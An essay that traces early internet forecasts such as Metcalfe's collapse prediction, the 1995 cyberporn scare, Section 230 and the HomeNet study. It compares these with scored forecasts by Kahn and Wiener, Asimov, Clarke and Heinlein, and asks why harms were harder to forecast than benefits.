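About 40 million people used the internet in 1996, so a gigalapse, or a billion lost user-hours, would have required all of them to lose access for 25 hours. Reaching that threshold no longer implies a general collapse. When Facebook and its other apps went down for about six hours in October 2021, some 3.5 billion users lost access to them, which amounts to roughly 20 gigalapses, but the rest of the internet kept working. Bradner (1997) had already argued in *Was Bob a year too early?* that the internet is a collection of separate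 providers, so serious trouble at one of them is not a collapse of the whole.

Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. On April 10, 1997, he asked a conference of web engineers in California whether he should, and they chanted "Eat, baby, eat!" According to Reuters' *Sage who warned of Net's collapse eats his words* (1997), he first offered to eat a slice of cake decorated to look like the column. The audience booed, so he blended the page with some liquid and drank it from a bowl.

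A few days later Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, told a mailing list of network operators "I was wrong", though he added that they had been lucky and that he stood by his story. Warnings sometimes prevent what they warn of, but this one probably did not, because he complained in the same message that internet providers had yet to cooperate as closely as he wanted.

Few forecasters in this history admitted an error so plainly, but Metcalfe later softened the admission. On a visit to Hong Kong, he told the South China Morning Post, in *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*, that he had predicted the internet would slow down and occasionally break down in 1996. It did both that year, but his original forecast was of a catastrophe.

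### The pornography alarm of 1995

On February 1, 1995, Senator James Exon of Nebraska introduced the Communications Decency Act, which proposed making it a crime to send or show indecent material to minors online. Exon argued that a child could "freely ride to on-line 'red light' districts". On June 15 the Senate voted 81 to 18 to pass a large telecommunications bill that included his rules, according to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which Barlow had co-founded.

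Eleven days later *Time* published a cover story called "Cyberporn", with a picture of a wide-eyed child at a keyboard. The story reported a study in the *Georgetown Law Journal* by Martin Rimm, an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm had gathered 917,410 listings of pictures, stories and film clips, nearly all from commercial "adult" bulletin boards. Most of these boards were not on the internet. Customers dialled a private number to reach them, and usually had to prove their age and pay. Rimm's software sorted the written descriptions into categories using a dictionary of 3,823 words, and he checked only about 10,000 of the images.

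The most quoted figure came from a different and much smaller part of the study. Rimm looked at 32 Usenet groups that carried images, classed 17 of them as pornographic, and counted 4,206 posts in those 17, or 83.5 percent of about 5,000 posts in all. On the day the cover story appeared, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images "all on the Internet" were pornographic. He had applied the Usenet percentage to the size of the bulletin board collection. Even 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, a sceptical article in a Columbia University magazine, wrongly traced the 83.5 percent to the bulletin boards.

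Rimm's own numbers implied that pornography was a small share of internet traffic. Usenet carried 11.5 percent of that traffic, and about 3 percent of its messages were in groups with pornographic images, so the share of all traffic was 0.115 × 0.03, or about 0.35 percent. Rimm replied that images are much larger than text messages and made up 22 percent of Usenet by volume, which gives 2.5 percent. Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, found Rimm's argument persuasive but the figure still modest. He also noted that Rimm's team had found R-rated or X-rated images on nine of the 11,576 websites it examined, a result *Time* had left out.

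Readers on the WELL, an online discussion service, did most of this checking within days. Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had raised doubts with *Time* before publication, but an exclusivity agreement kept her from seeing the full study. The law journal did not use peer review. Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the cover story, told the Associated Press (*Internet Porn Survey Debated*, 1995) that he had cut a sentence distinguishing the bulletin boards from the internet because he needed to lose 50 lines and it was "one of the most clunky sentences in the story".

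*Time* ran a partial correction on July 24, and Grassley dropped Rimm from the witness list for a Senate hearing. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) called the *Time* story by far the worst of his career. He also recalled that Rimm, while still at high school, had published a survey of teenage gambling in Atlantic City. Casino operators criticised the survey as flawed, but the New Jersey legislature raised the gambling age anyway.

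Elmer-DeWitt believes that Exon and a colleague had seen some of Rimm's findings before sponsoring the Act. That is possible, since *Time* had written about Rimm in November 1994, but the Senate voted before the study was published. Senators already feared online pornography, and the study gave them a statistic about it.

The alarm about online pornography was far off as a description of 1995 but much more accurate as a forecast. In a 2022 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, 73 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had seen pornography online. Researchers still disagree about how much it harms them. Exon had focused from the start on what children could access, and critics who remember only the Rimm affair give him too little credit for that.

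### How Section 230 outlived the law around it

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted companies to protect children voluntarily, but a recent court ruling had made that legally risky. Volunteers for Prodigy, an online service, removed offensive messages from its boards. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued. (Its founders later pleaded guilty to fraud.) In May 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy was responsible for the post, as a newspaper publisher would be, because it controlled what appeared on its boards. An earlier court had cleared CompuServe, which did not review posts in advance. A company could therefore avoid liability by not moderating posts. Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*.

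The Cox-Wyden amendment passed the House on August 4, 1995, by 420 votes to 4. Under it, a website would not count as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted, and would not be liable for removing material in good faith. Congress included both this measure and Exon's in the final telecommunications act, where Cox and Wyden's became Section 230.

Exon's part lasted less than 17 months. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Act suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. It did not define "indecent" or let parents decide what their own children could see, and Congress had held no hearings on the particular problems it raised. Stevens thought filtering software for parents might work as well with less harm to speech. The justices left the ban on obscene material in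 place.

The government had also argued that indecent material was driving people away from the internet. Stevens called this "singularly unpersuasive" because the network was growing so fast. His opinion repeated a forecast of 200 million users by 1999, which was close to ITU's estimate of 190 million for July of that year.

Section 230 remained, and courts interpreted it broadly. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The ads listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive and threatening calls and asked AOL to take the posts down. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred his suit against AOL, even though the company had known about the posts. Courts have since used Section 230 to dismiss claims of negligence and housing discrimination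 as well as defamation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024).

Legislators worried about indecency thus also decided who would be liable for harassment, false rumours and many kinds of fraud. The 1982 videotex study had left out customers who harm one another, and Congress did not look closely at them in 1995 either. The rule shielded the companies best placed to reduce these harms from liability, the kind of incentive problem Ross Anderson described in computer security.

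Some critics say that Section 230 was half of a bargain and became unfair when the Supreme Court struck down the other half. Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020) recounts Cox's reply that he and Wyden wrote it as a rebuke to Senator Exon. He is right about its origin, though most members of Congress voted for both measures. Cox also argues that without Section 230, restaurants could sue Yelp over bad reviews.

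People probably blame Section 230 for too much. Most hateful or misleading posts are legal in the United States, so websites could publish them with or without the law. Brannon and Holmes (2024) add in *Section 230* that the First Amendment might still block some lawsuits if Congress repealed it. In Europe, a rough comparison, websites have been able to lose their protection since 2000 if they ignore notices about illegal posts, and harassment and false news are still common online. A similar rule would have helped Zeran, but it would have done little about the larger arguments over politics and mental health.

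Both halves of the 1996 law are now changing. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. Exon had insisted in 1996 that the internet was "infinitely changeable" and could accommodate such checks. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a feature that displayed a user's speed, because their complaint was about the product's design, not anyone's posts. Families and school districts have made similar arguments in lawsuits that blame social media for children's depression and anxiety.

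### The HomeNet study

In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* that computers and networks "isolate us from one another". That same year, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon began testing a similar idea in a project called HomeNet. They gave Pittsburgh families a computer, a phone line and free internet access, and recorded how many hours each person spent online. Participants answered questions about depression, loneliness, stress, how much they talked with their families and how many people they saw, both before they connected and one to two years later.

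In 1998, Kraut and colleagues published "Internet Paradox", a study of 169 people in 73 households. People who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed, talked less with their families and saw fewer people. Kraut said the team was "shocked", because the participants had mostly used the internet to communicate. They suggested that weak friendships online were taking time from stronger ones offline.

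The effects were small. According to *The New York Times*, each extra hour a week online was associated with an increase of 0.02 points (0.4 percent) on the loneliness scale and 0.03 points (1 percent) on the depression scale, and with the loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. For someone online five hours a week, the increases would be 2 percent in loneliness and 5 percent in depression.

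The study had no comparison group of families without internet access. The researchers had also recruited unusually sociable people, such as board members of community organisations and students on school newspapers, together with their families. Unusually sociable people tend to become a little less so over time, and teenagers' lives change anyway. These problems alone would not explain why heavier users changed more, but the heaviest users may have differed from the rest in other ways.

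Kraut and colleagues then followed up 208 people, drawn from the full HomeNet sample rather than only the 169 in the first paper. In 2002 they reported that most of the negative effects had faded after about three years, though heavier use was still associated with more stress. They also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, heavier internet users generally communicated more, were more involved with others and felt better. Extroverts gained most, while introverts and people with little support from friends and family did worse.

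The second study was meant to be an experiment. The researchers gave free internet access to randomly chosen households, but within a year most of the others had bought their own. Kraut and colleagues suggested that the results might have changed since 1998 because participants had learned to use the internet better, or because the internet itself had improved as more of their friends and relatives joined it.

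### What happened when people left social media

Social media gave researchers better opportunities for experiments. In the four-week Facebook experiment mentioned earlier, Hunt Allcott and colleagues chose at random who would leave. Those who left gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Happiness and life satisfaction rose, depression and anxiety fell, and loneliness did not clearly change.

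In 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied how Facebook's arrival affected whole communities. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other colleges at different times, so they could compare students' answers to a national health survey before and after it arrived. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effects were larger for students who were likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus.

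| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraut and colleagues, 1998 | 169 new internet users over one to two years | Loneliness up 0.4 percent for each weekly hour online |
| Kraut and colleagues, 2002 | 208 people from the full HomeNet sample after about three years | Most negative effects gone |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Four weeks without Facebook | Well-being up 0.09 standard deviations |
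| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | Students before and after Facebook reached their college | Mental health down 0.085 standard deviations |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram, against one week | Emotional state up 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) standard deviations |

The last experiment in the table was part of Meta's 2020 election research and included more than 35,000 people. Its Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and its Instagram effect from women under 25.

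Reviewers who combine the smaller experiments disagree about whether giving up social media makes people feel better. Christopher Ferguson averaged 27 experiments in 2024 and found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2025 Johannes Thrul and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments by length and found two opposite effects that the average had hidden. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by about 0.17 standard deviations, and longer ones made them feel better by about the same amount. The early decline looks like withdrawal. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues, however, reviewed ten studies that year and found no significant benefit from abstaining. A common weakness of the experiments is that participants know they have given up social media, and many expect to feel better for it.

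In another study, published in 2025 by John Torous and colleagues, 295 young adults chose to cut back on social media for a week. Their symptoms of depression fell by about 25 percent and their anxiety by 16 percent, but their loneliness did not change significantly. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so the improvements may partly reflect the volunteers' expectations.

### The dispute over small effects

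In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. They compared this link to the one between well-being and eating potatoes. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge replied that the average combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of 0.15 to 0.2. Orben and Przybylski's figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, roughly a third as large.

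A parent deciding about one child might reasonably ignore a small average effect, but a health minister should not, because it can still matter in a large population. If 10 percent of students score above the threshold for serious depression and scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's score by 0.085 standard deviations would increase that share to about 11.6 percent, or about 1,600 more students in every 100,000.

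The experiments may also miss effects on groups. Someone who quits Instagram while their friends stay loses touch with them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted about $47 to give up Instagram for a month on their own, but on average would pay $10 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. This supports Haidt's argument that social media is partly a trap that people stay in because others do, but it does not show how much depression the trap causes.

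Most of these participants were adults, although the public argument is mainly about children. In early 2026, University of Manchester researchers reported on about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 they had followed for three school years. Pupils who spent more time on social media or games did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. Orben and colleagues planned a randomised trial with about 4,000 pupils in Bradford for 2026. Australia had already begun barring children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025.

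### Was loneliness a false alarm?

The fear that the internet would make people lonelier was mostly a false alarm for the internet that Stoll and Kraut knew. Matthew Clark and colleagues combined surveys of American students and found that loneliness fell slightly among college students between 1978 and 2009, and among high school students between 1991 and 2012. The public came online partway through both periods.

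Twenge and colleagues reported in 2021 that teenagers' loneliness at school had risen between 2012 and 2018 in 36 of 37 countries. The timing fits the spread of smartphones and social media, but comparing trends can't rule out other causes. The experiments have found small effects on depression and anxiety more often than on loneliness, a pattern closer to Cascio's complaint that futurists had overlooked emotion.

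HomeNet participants used a shared family computer to send email and visit chat rooms, and most of the people they knew were not online. Teenagers in 2018 carried phones, and nearly everyone they knew was on the same few apps. Kraut and colleagues could not have measured social comparison on a feed in 1995. Their own explanation, that online contacts replace closer friends, weakened once those friends came online too. The 1998 paper studied a different technology, so it was not an early warning about social media. People who now cite it as one usually leave out the 2002 paper.

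## How forecasts about other technologies fared

Internet forecasters were better at estimating how many people would connect than at foreseeing how it would affect them. People who scored older forecasts, on subjects from telephones to space travel, found the same weakness. Fewer than half of the predictions in the main collections came true, and predictions about machines did better than predictions about their effects. The claim that forecasters see benefits and miss harms is harder to test on other technologies, because the scorers did not count the two separately.

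### The telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected 186 old predictions about the telephone and studied what separated the good ones from the bad. According to Book and Frontani, he found it hard to say what kind of person forecast well, but the best forecasts came from people who considered both whether a service was technically possible and whether enough customers would pay for it. Few of the forecasters analysed the market.

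Alexander Graham Bell made one of the good forecasts about the telephone in an 1878 letter to the organisers of a telephone company in London. He described wires running from homes and shops to a central office that could connect any two customers, and other wires linking cities. At the time, most customers rented a pair of telephones joined by a single line. By contrast, the people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were mostly journalists and reformers, who did not run telephone companies or police forces.

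Pool's lesson may partly reflect who was in charge, since Bell's associates built the network Bell had described and his forecast was therefore also a plan. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, a friend told Theodore Vail, later the most important executive at AT&T, that his plan failed the test of common sense. Vail ignored the friend and succeeded, but if he had failed, the friend would now look like the good forecaster.

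Most of Pool's forecasters wrote about economics, but some people predicted social effects. According to Elon University, they expected the telephone to bring world peace, reduce loneliness, help both the police and criminals, invade privacy and ruin the art of writing. Several of these are hard to score because opposite predictions both came true. For example, police and criminals both used the telephone. It also let people do business without leaving home, but let strangers interrupt them there.

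Knowing the market did not help much in predicting social uses. The sociologist Claude Fischer found in 1988 that American telephone companies promoted the telephone for business and household errands for decades, and often discouraged people from chatting on it. They did not seriously sell it as a way to keep up with friends and family until the 1920s. The 1982 videotex study made a similar mistake by concentrating on customers' dealings with companies.

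### "The Year 2000"

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported eight experts' ratings of each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 meaning "Not Yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent were accurate by that standard.

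Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the results for the charitable grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated was human hibernation for months or years, followed by the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave probabilities of 17 to 83 percent (odds of 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1), so they must have considered the 100 on the first list more than 83 percent likely. If they had put exactly 83 percent on each of those 100 and 45 came true, their Brier score would be about 0.39, worse than the 0.25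 they would get by putting 50 percent on everything. At 92.5 percent it would be 0.47.

The 45 percent hit rate is harder to interpret than the overconfidence. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, so there is no benchmark to compare it with. The judges also disagreed with one another, especially over vague entries such as new techniques for keeping fit.

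The experts judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, defence and aerospace. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend that then continued. Internet forecasters in the 1990s were working in the same unusually predictable field, which may be why Cerf's forecast of the number of users was so close.

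### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The most detailed scoring covers three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned it from a small firm called Arb Research. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, says he chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for their record as forecasters. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and none of their stories, extracted the predictions about technology, and marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky's totals cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the author's average time horizon.

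Arb also recorded whether each prediction was about what technology could do or about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gave totals for all the predictions and for the purely technical ones, and the last column below is the difference between them. All the figures exclude the 69 ambiguous cases and near misses.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Economy and culture |
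|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted the technology more accurately than its effects. The gap is smallest for Clarke, who made most of the predictions, and largest for Asimov, whose technical score is based on only 15 predictions.

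Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same gap in predictions that Americans made over those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. The historian Jill Lepore reached a similar conclusion about a 1968 book of essays that tried to describe 2018. Most of the machines the essayists expected now exist, she wrote, but most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated" (quoted in The Frailest Thing, *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). One of the essayists, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly expected that people would use the telephone network for pictures, text and the remote control of computers as well as voices, but he said he could not guess what this would do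 to the world.

### Is 44 percent "fine"?

Karnofsky thought the three writers' record looked "fine", with Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two in the air.

Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark, and relies on how difficult the predictions were. Arb's scorers rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The writers were right on 25 of the 62 predictions rated 4 or 5, or 40 percent, nearly as often as on the rest. Hindsight bias probably lowers that figure, because predictions that came true tend to look easier afterwards.

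Karnofsky had a reason to want this result, because he had argued that artificial intelligence could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can forecast so far ahead.

Dan Luu, the software engineer who reviewed well-known futurists, thought Karnofsky had rounded up. Luu had taken names from Wikipedia's list of futurists and marked their predictions strictly as written. The best score was 10 percent. He made several objections to the Arb figures:

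- Arb put near misses in the same category as ambiguous predictions, and Karnofsky then dropped the whole category. Luu would count a near miss as a miss.
- Some of the "right" answers said only that something "may well" happen, which cannot be wrong. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.
- Others said that a trend already under way would continue.
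- Arb itself had described most of the predictions as very vague, so Luu thought nobody should compare their hit rate with that of precise forecasts.

If all 69 omitted cases were misses, the overall rate would fall from 44 to 37 percent, and Asimov's from 44 to 35. Luu's rule would give a figure in between, and he accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists on his list. The objection about vague predictions is more serious than the one about omitted cases, because it could affect many of the 171 predictions counted as right and no simple recalculation can correct for it.

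Assessments disagree most about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. An often repeated claim is that 86 percent of his predictions were correct. Luu checked the list of predictions behind that claim and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent, including safe predictions such as the absence of a giant economic collapse. Volunteers had separately judged 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky added up all their votes and found that "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" by almost three to one. Luu averaged the votes on each prediction and found that only three of the 105 were rated true. Karnofsky still calls the record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", because he gives Kurzweil credit for bold predictions that come true late.

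Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and he treats their overconfidence as a separate fault. Luu asks whether a reader should rely on a given prediction, and someone who sounds certain but is right 44 percent of the time is a poor guide. Luu's stricter reading is better for anyone who had to act on a forecast.

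The evidence about expertise also conflicts. Luu found that forecasters who knew a subject deeply did much better than the futurists, but he admits that he picked those forecasters from memory. Wise found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. His sample ended in 1940, but he did not choose his experts for having been right.

### One prediction, three scores

In 1949 Heinlein wrote that "all aircraft will be controlled by a giant radar net" covering a whole continent and run by an electronic "brain". Arb first scored this as correct, apparently because planes have autopilots and the US Air Force had run an airborne command post. Commenting on Karnofsky's post, a reader objected that Heinlein had meant computers actively controlling the planes, which has not happened. In 1980 Heinlein had written that such a system "ought to be built". Arb's data collector agreed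 to change the score to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the forecast was plainly wrong.

If this prediction was one of Heinlein's 19 right answers, leaving it out as ambiguous would lower his rate from 31.7 to 30.5 percent, and counting it as wrong would lower it to 30.0. One disputed prediction makes little difference. But a scorer who credits a prediction whenever something similar exists will do so hundreds of times, and the total will reflect the scorer's generosity as much as the forecaster's skill.

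A prediction's context can also count against the forecaster. Eight years before the first satellite, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this as a miss, which the same reader thought was wrong. But the sentence comes from a passage about old people moving to the Moon for their health, and the data collector took it as a forecast of mass travel.

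### A language model as the judge

*Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, published in January 2025 by Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting organisation, describes an attempt to automate Arb's work. The test covered one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had taken 14 predictions from it, and OpenAI's o1 model extracted 15. Ten of Arb's predictions had a match in the model's list, and seven of those ten received the same score. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher, which puts them a little closer to Luu's assessment.

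The test is too small to settle the argument over the writers, but it showed that hit rates also depend on how the scorer divides a text into predictions. Spicer thinks the model missed two of Arb's predictions, about a space station and a return to the Moon, because it had merged them with other statements about space. A forecaster who is wrong about space in general could therefore have one miss or four. An earlier model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. Spicer did not calculate Brier scores because Asimov had given no probabilities.

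### Benefits and harms

Arb sorted predictions into technology, economy and culture, and Albright sorted them by field. Luu's scores do not separate technical predictions from social ones. None of the three recorded whether a prediction described something good or bad, so the evidence about harms comes from individual cases.

The collections listed some harms as technical achievements. Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations included linked computer files of personal information and new techniques for monitoring and controlling people. In the 1968 book that Lepore reviewed, Pool wrote that researchers would one day be able to sit at a desk and combine people's shopping, school and social security records. He asked whether they would have the legal right to do so, and left the question open. Both forecasts described a capability well, but neither gave the likelihood or size of the harm it might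 do.

Luu noticed that nearly all the futurists on his list described only advantages. For example, several expected factories around the world to receive parts just in time, but none mentioned that one interruption could then stop production in many places, as happened during the pandemic. This resembles the popular claim about early internet forecasts.

Pessimists were no more accurate, in Luu's informal view. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and the death rate fell. Ehrlich's error is easy to see because he gave a size and a date, which few of the internet's critics did. He later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", much as Metcalfe changed his definition of a collapse.

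Other warnings were right and came early. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Rich countries began to phase it out in the 1970s. People remember Henderson because he was right, so his case can't show how often such warnings come true. A better estimate would require labelling every prediction in a whole collection as a benefit or a harm. Arb's predictions are already public, and the Big Three's 458 predictions would be a reasonable place to start.

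## Why benefits were easier to forecast than harms

The people who scored older forecasts did not count benefits and harms separately, so the comparison depends mainly on the internet cases.

| Case | Benefits | Harms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000*, 1967 | About 45 of 100 innovations arrived | Monitoring of people, listed as an achievement | Benefits overestimated |
| Ware and other specialists, 1967–1994 | Not their subject | Data misuse and break-ins, explained but without sizes | Harms arrived, and few people had acted |
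| Videotex study, 1982 | Uses mostly right, politics wrong | Six named, none clearly wrong | Hopes failed more often than fears |
| Newspapers and *Wired*, 1993–95 | Many, a few with dates | About one statement in eight | Harms mostly named only |
| Collapse, pornography and loneliness, 1995–98 | Little said | All three | Two false alarms, and one harm that grew later |
| Online division, 1996–2001 | World harmony and freer politics | Separate groups, under stated conditions | Critics closer, but they claimed less |
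| "The Long Boom", 1997 | Growth almost twice the actual rate | Ten, none from the network itself | Benefits too large, network's harms missed |
| Commerce Department and Forrester, 1997–2000 | Right direction, sizes from a quarter to twice the outcome | One sentence | Harms named only |
| Brookings, 2001 | Productivity right at first | Monopoly, in a parenthesis | Harm named only |
| Expert surveys, 2004–2011 | Better on equipment than on behaviour | Surveillance right, devastating attack wrong, emotion overlooked | Mixed |

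Forecasters gave sizes and dates mainly to benefits, and they often got them wrong. Few important harms went entirely unmentioned, but forecasters usually didn't say how large they would be or when they would occur. Benefits were therefore easier to state in a form that somebody could check or invest in, though they were no easier to get right.

The cases differ mostly in what the forecasters set out to find. Ware's committees and the videotex team looked for problems and found many. Schwartz and Leyden set out to describe a boom and hardly mentioned any harm from the network.

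### Benefits have sponsors, and harms often need extra steps

A company chooses the benefit it wants to sell and spends money to bring it about. Forecasting online shopping in 1998 partly meant reading retailers' plans. Companies can fail, as Knight-Ridder did with Viewtron, but they are trying to make the forecast come true. Most harms have no company behind them and appear only after people change how they use a product.

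*Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, gives the example of MS-DOS, the operating system of the early IBM PC. Its designers built it for one person using one isolated machine. When people connected their computers to networks, the risks changed and MS-DOS became unsuitable.

The harms of social media feeds depended on more steps than many of the internet's benefits did. Suppose someone in 1995 had foreseen four conditions: most people would join, advertising would pay for the service, software would choose what each person saw, and phones would keep it within reach all day. If each condition had a 60 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four was 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, so a forecaster could reasonably have thought each step likely but the combination unlikely.

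This explanation doesn't fit privacy well. The leak of household data that the 1982 team warned about required little more than customers. Some harms also have sponsors, such as the foreign governments that worried Ware.

Benefits that needed extra steps also arrived late. Working from home required employers to change their habits, and many did so only during the pandemic. Some expected benefits may reverse. Bliss and colleagues point out that self-driving cars may be more efficient per mile, but total emissions could rise if people travel many more miles. How hard an effect is to forecast seems to depend more on the number of steps than on whether the effect is good or bad.

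Benefits were also easier to quantify. Companies paid Forrester for forecasts in dollars because they had to decide how much to invest, while manipulation has no obvious unit and no market for forecasts of it. But the Commerce Department gave a dollar figure for online trade and none for online crime, which it could also have measured in dollars.

### Twenty possible harms

A forecaster can be confident that something will go wrong without knowing what. If twenty possible harms are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). On average two will happen, but any particular one probably won't.

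Suppose there are twenty possible harms, each with a 10 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who answers "no" to all twenty will be right on eighteen of them on average, but will miss every harm that happens. A firm prediction that any one of them will happen will be wrong nine times out of ten. The best forecast is 10 percent for each, but the usual scoring hardly rewards it. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09, against 0.10 for answering "no" to all twenty.

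Why benefits were easier to forecast than harms depends on whether the harms were connected. Spam, fraud and harassment all became more serious as more people went online, so they partly shared a cause.

| How the twenty harms are connected | Chance of at least one | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 88% | 2 |
| They need a mass audience, which has a 50 percent chance, and then each has a 20 percent chance | 49% | 2 |
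| All happen or none does | 10% | 2 |

Each harm still has a 10 percent chance in every row, but harms with a shared cause tend to occur together. In the second row, a network with a mass audience has a 99 percent chance of at least one harm, and four on average. The first harm shows that the audience is there, which doubles the chance of each remaining harm from 10 to 20 percent. Harms can also exclude one another, which raises the chance of at least one above 88 percent. For instance, the collapse that Metcalfe expected would have prevented many of the harms of mass use.

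The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows how many separate harms were possible in 1995. The same arithmetic applies to twenty hoped-for products. But an investor can back twenty companies and make money if one succeeds, while a legislator would struggle to justify twenty laws by arguing that one or two of them will probably be needed.

People also tend to forget whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems". Another group, whose diagram left out three branches, including the ignition, should have put about 47 percent there but put only 14 percent. Readers of the Commerce Department's 1998 list of harms probably gave just as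 little weight to its "as-yet unknown problems".

### Who was quoted and who was heard

Book and Frontani found that people with a stake in the internet made most of the predictions that the press printed. That helps explain which subjects got attention, since someone selling music online will think about customers before thinking about record shops. But Metcalfe, who had founded a networking company, still predicted a collapse. Forrester sold forecasts to businesses, and its forecasts were far too low in 1995 and far too high from 1999, so a wish to please customers can't explain both errors.

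The press also printed some good warnings. Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the US National Security Agency, said the biggest threats to privacy would come from "what we reveal willingly". He also expected foreign governments to look for ways to control the network as they came to understand its power. Barlow dismissed such efforts in 1996, but Baker turned out to be right about China.

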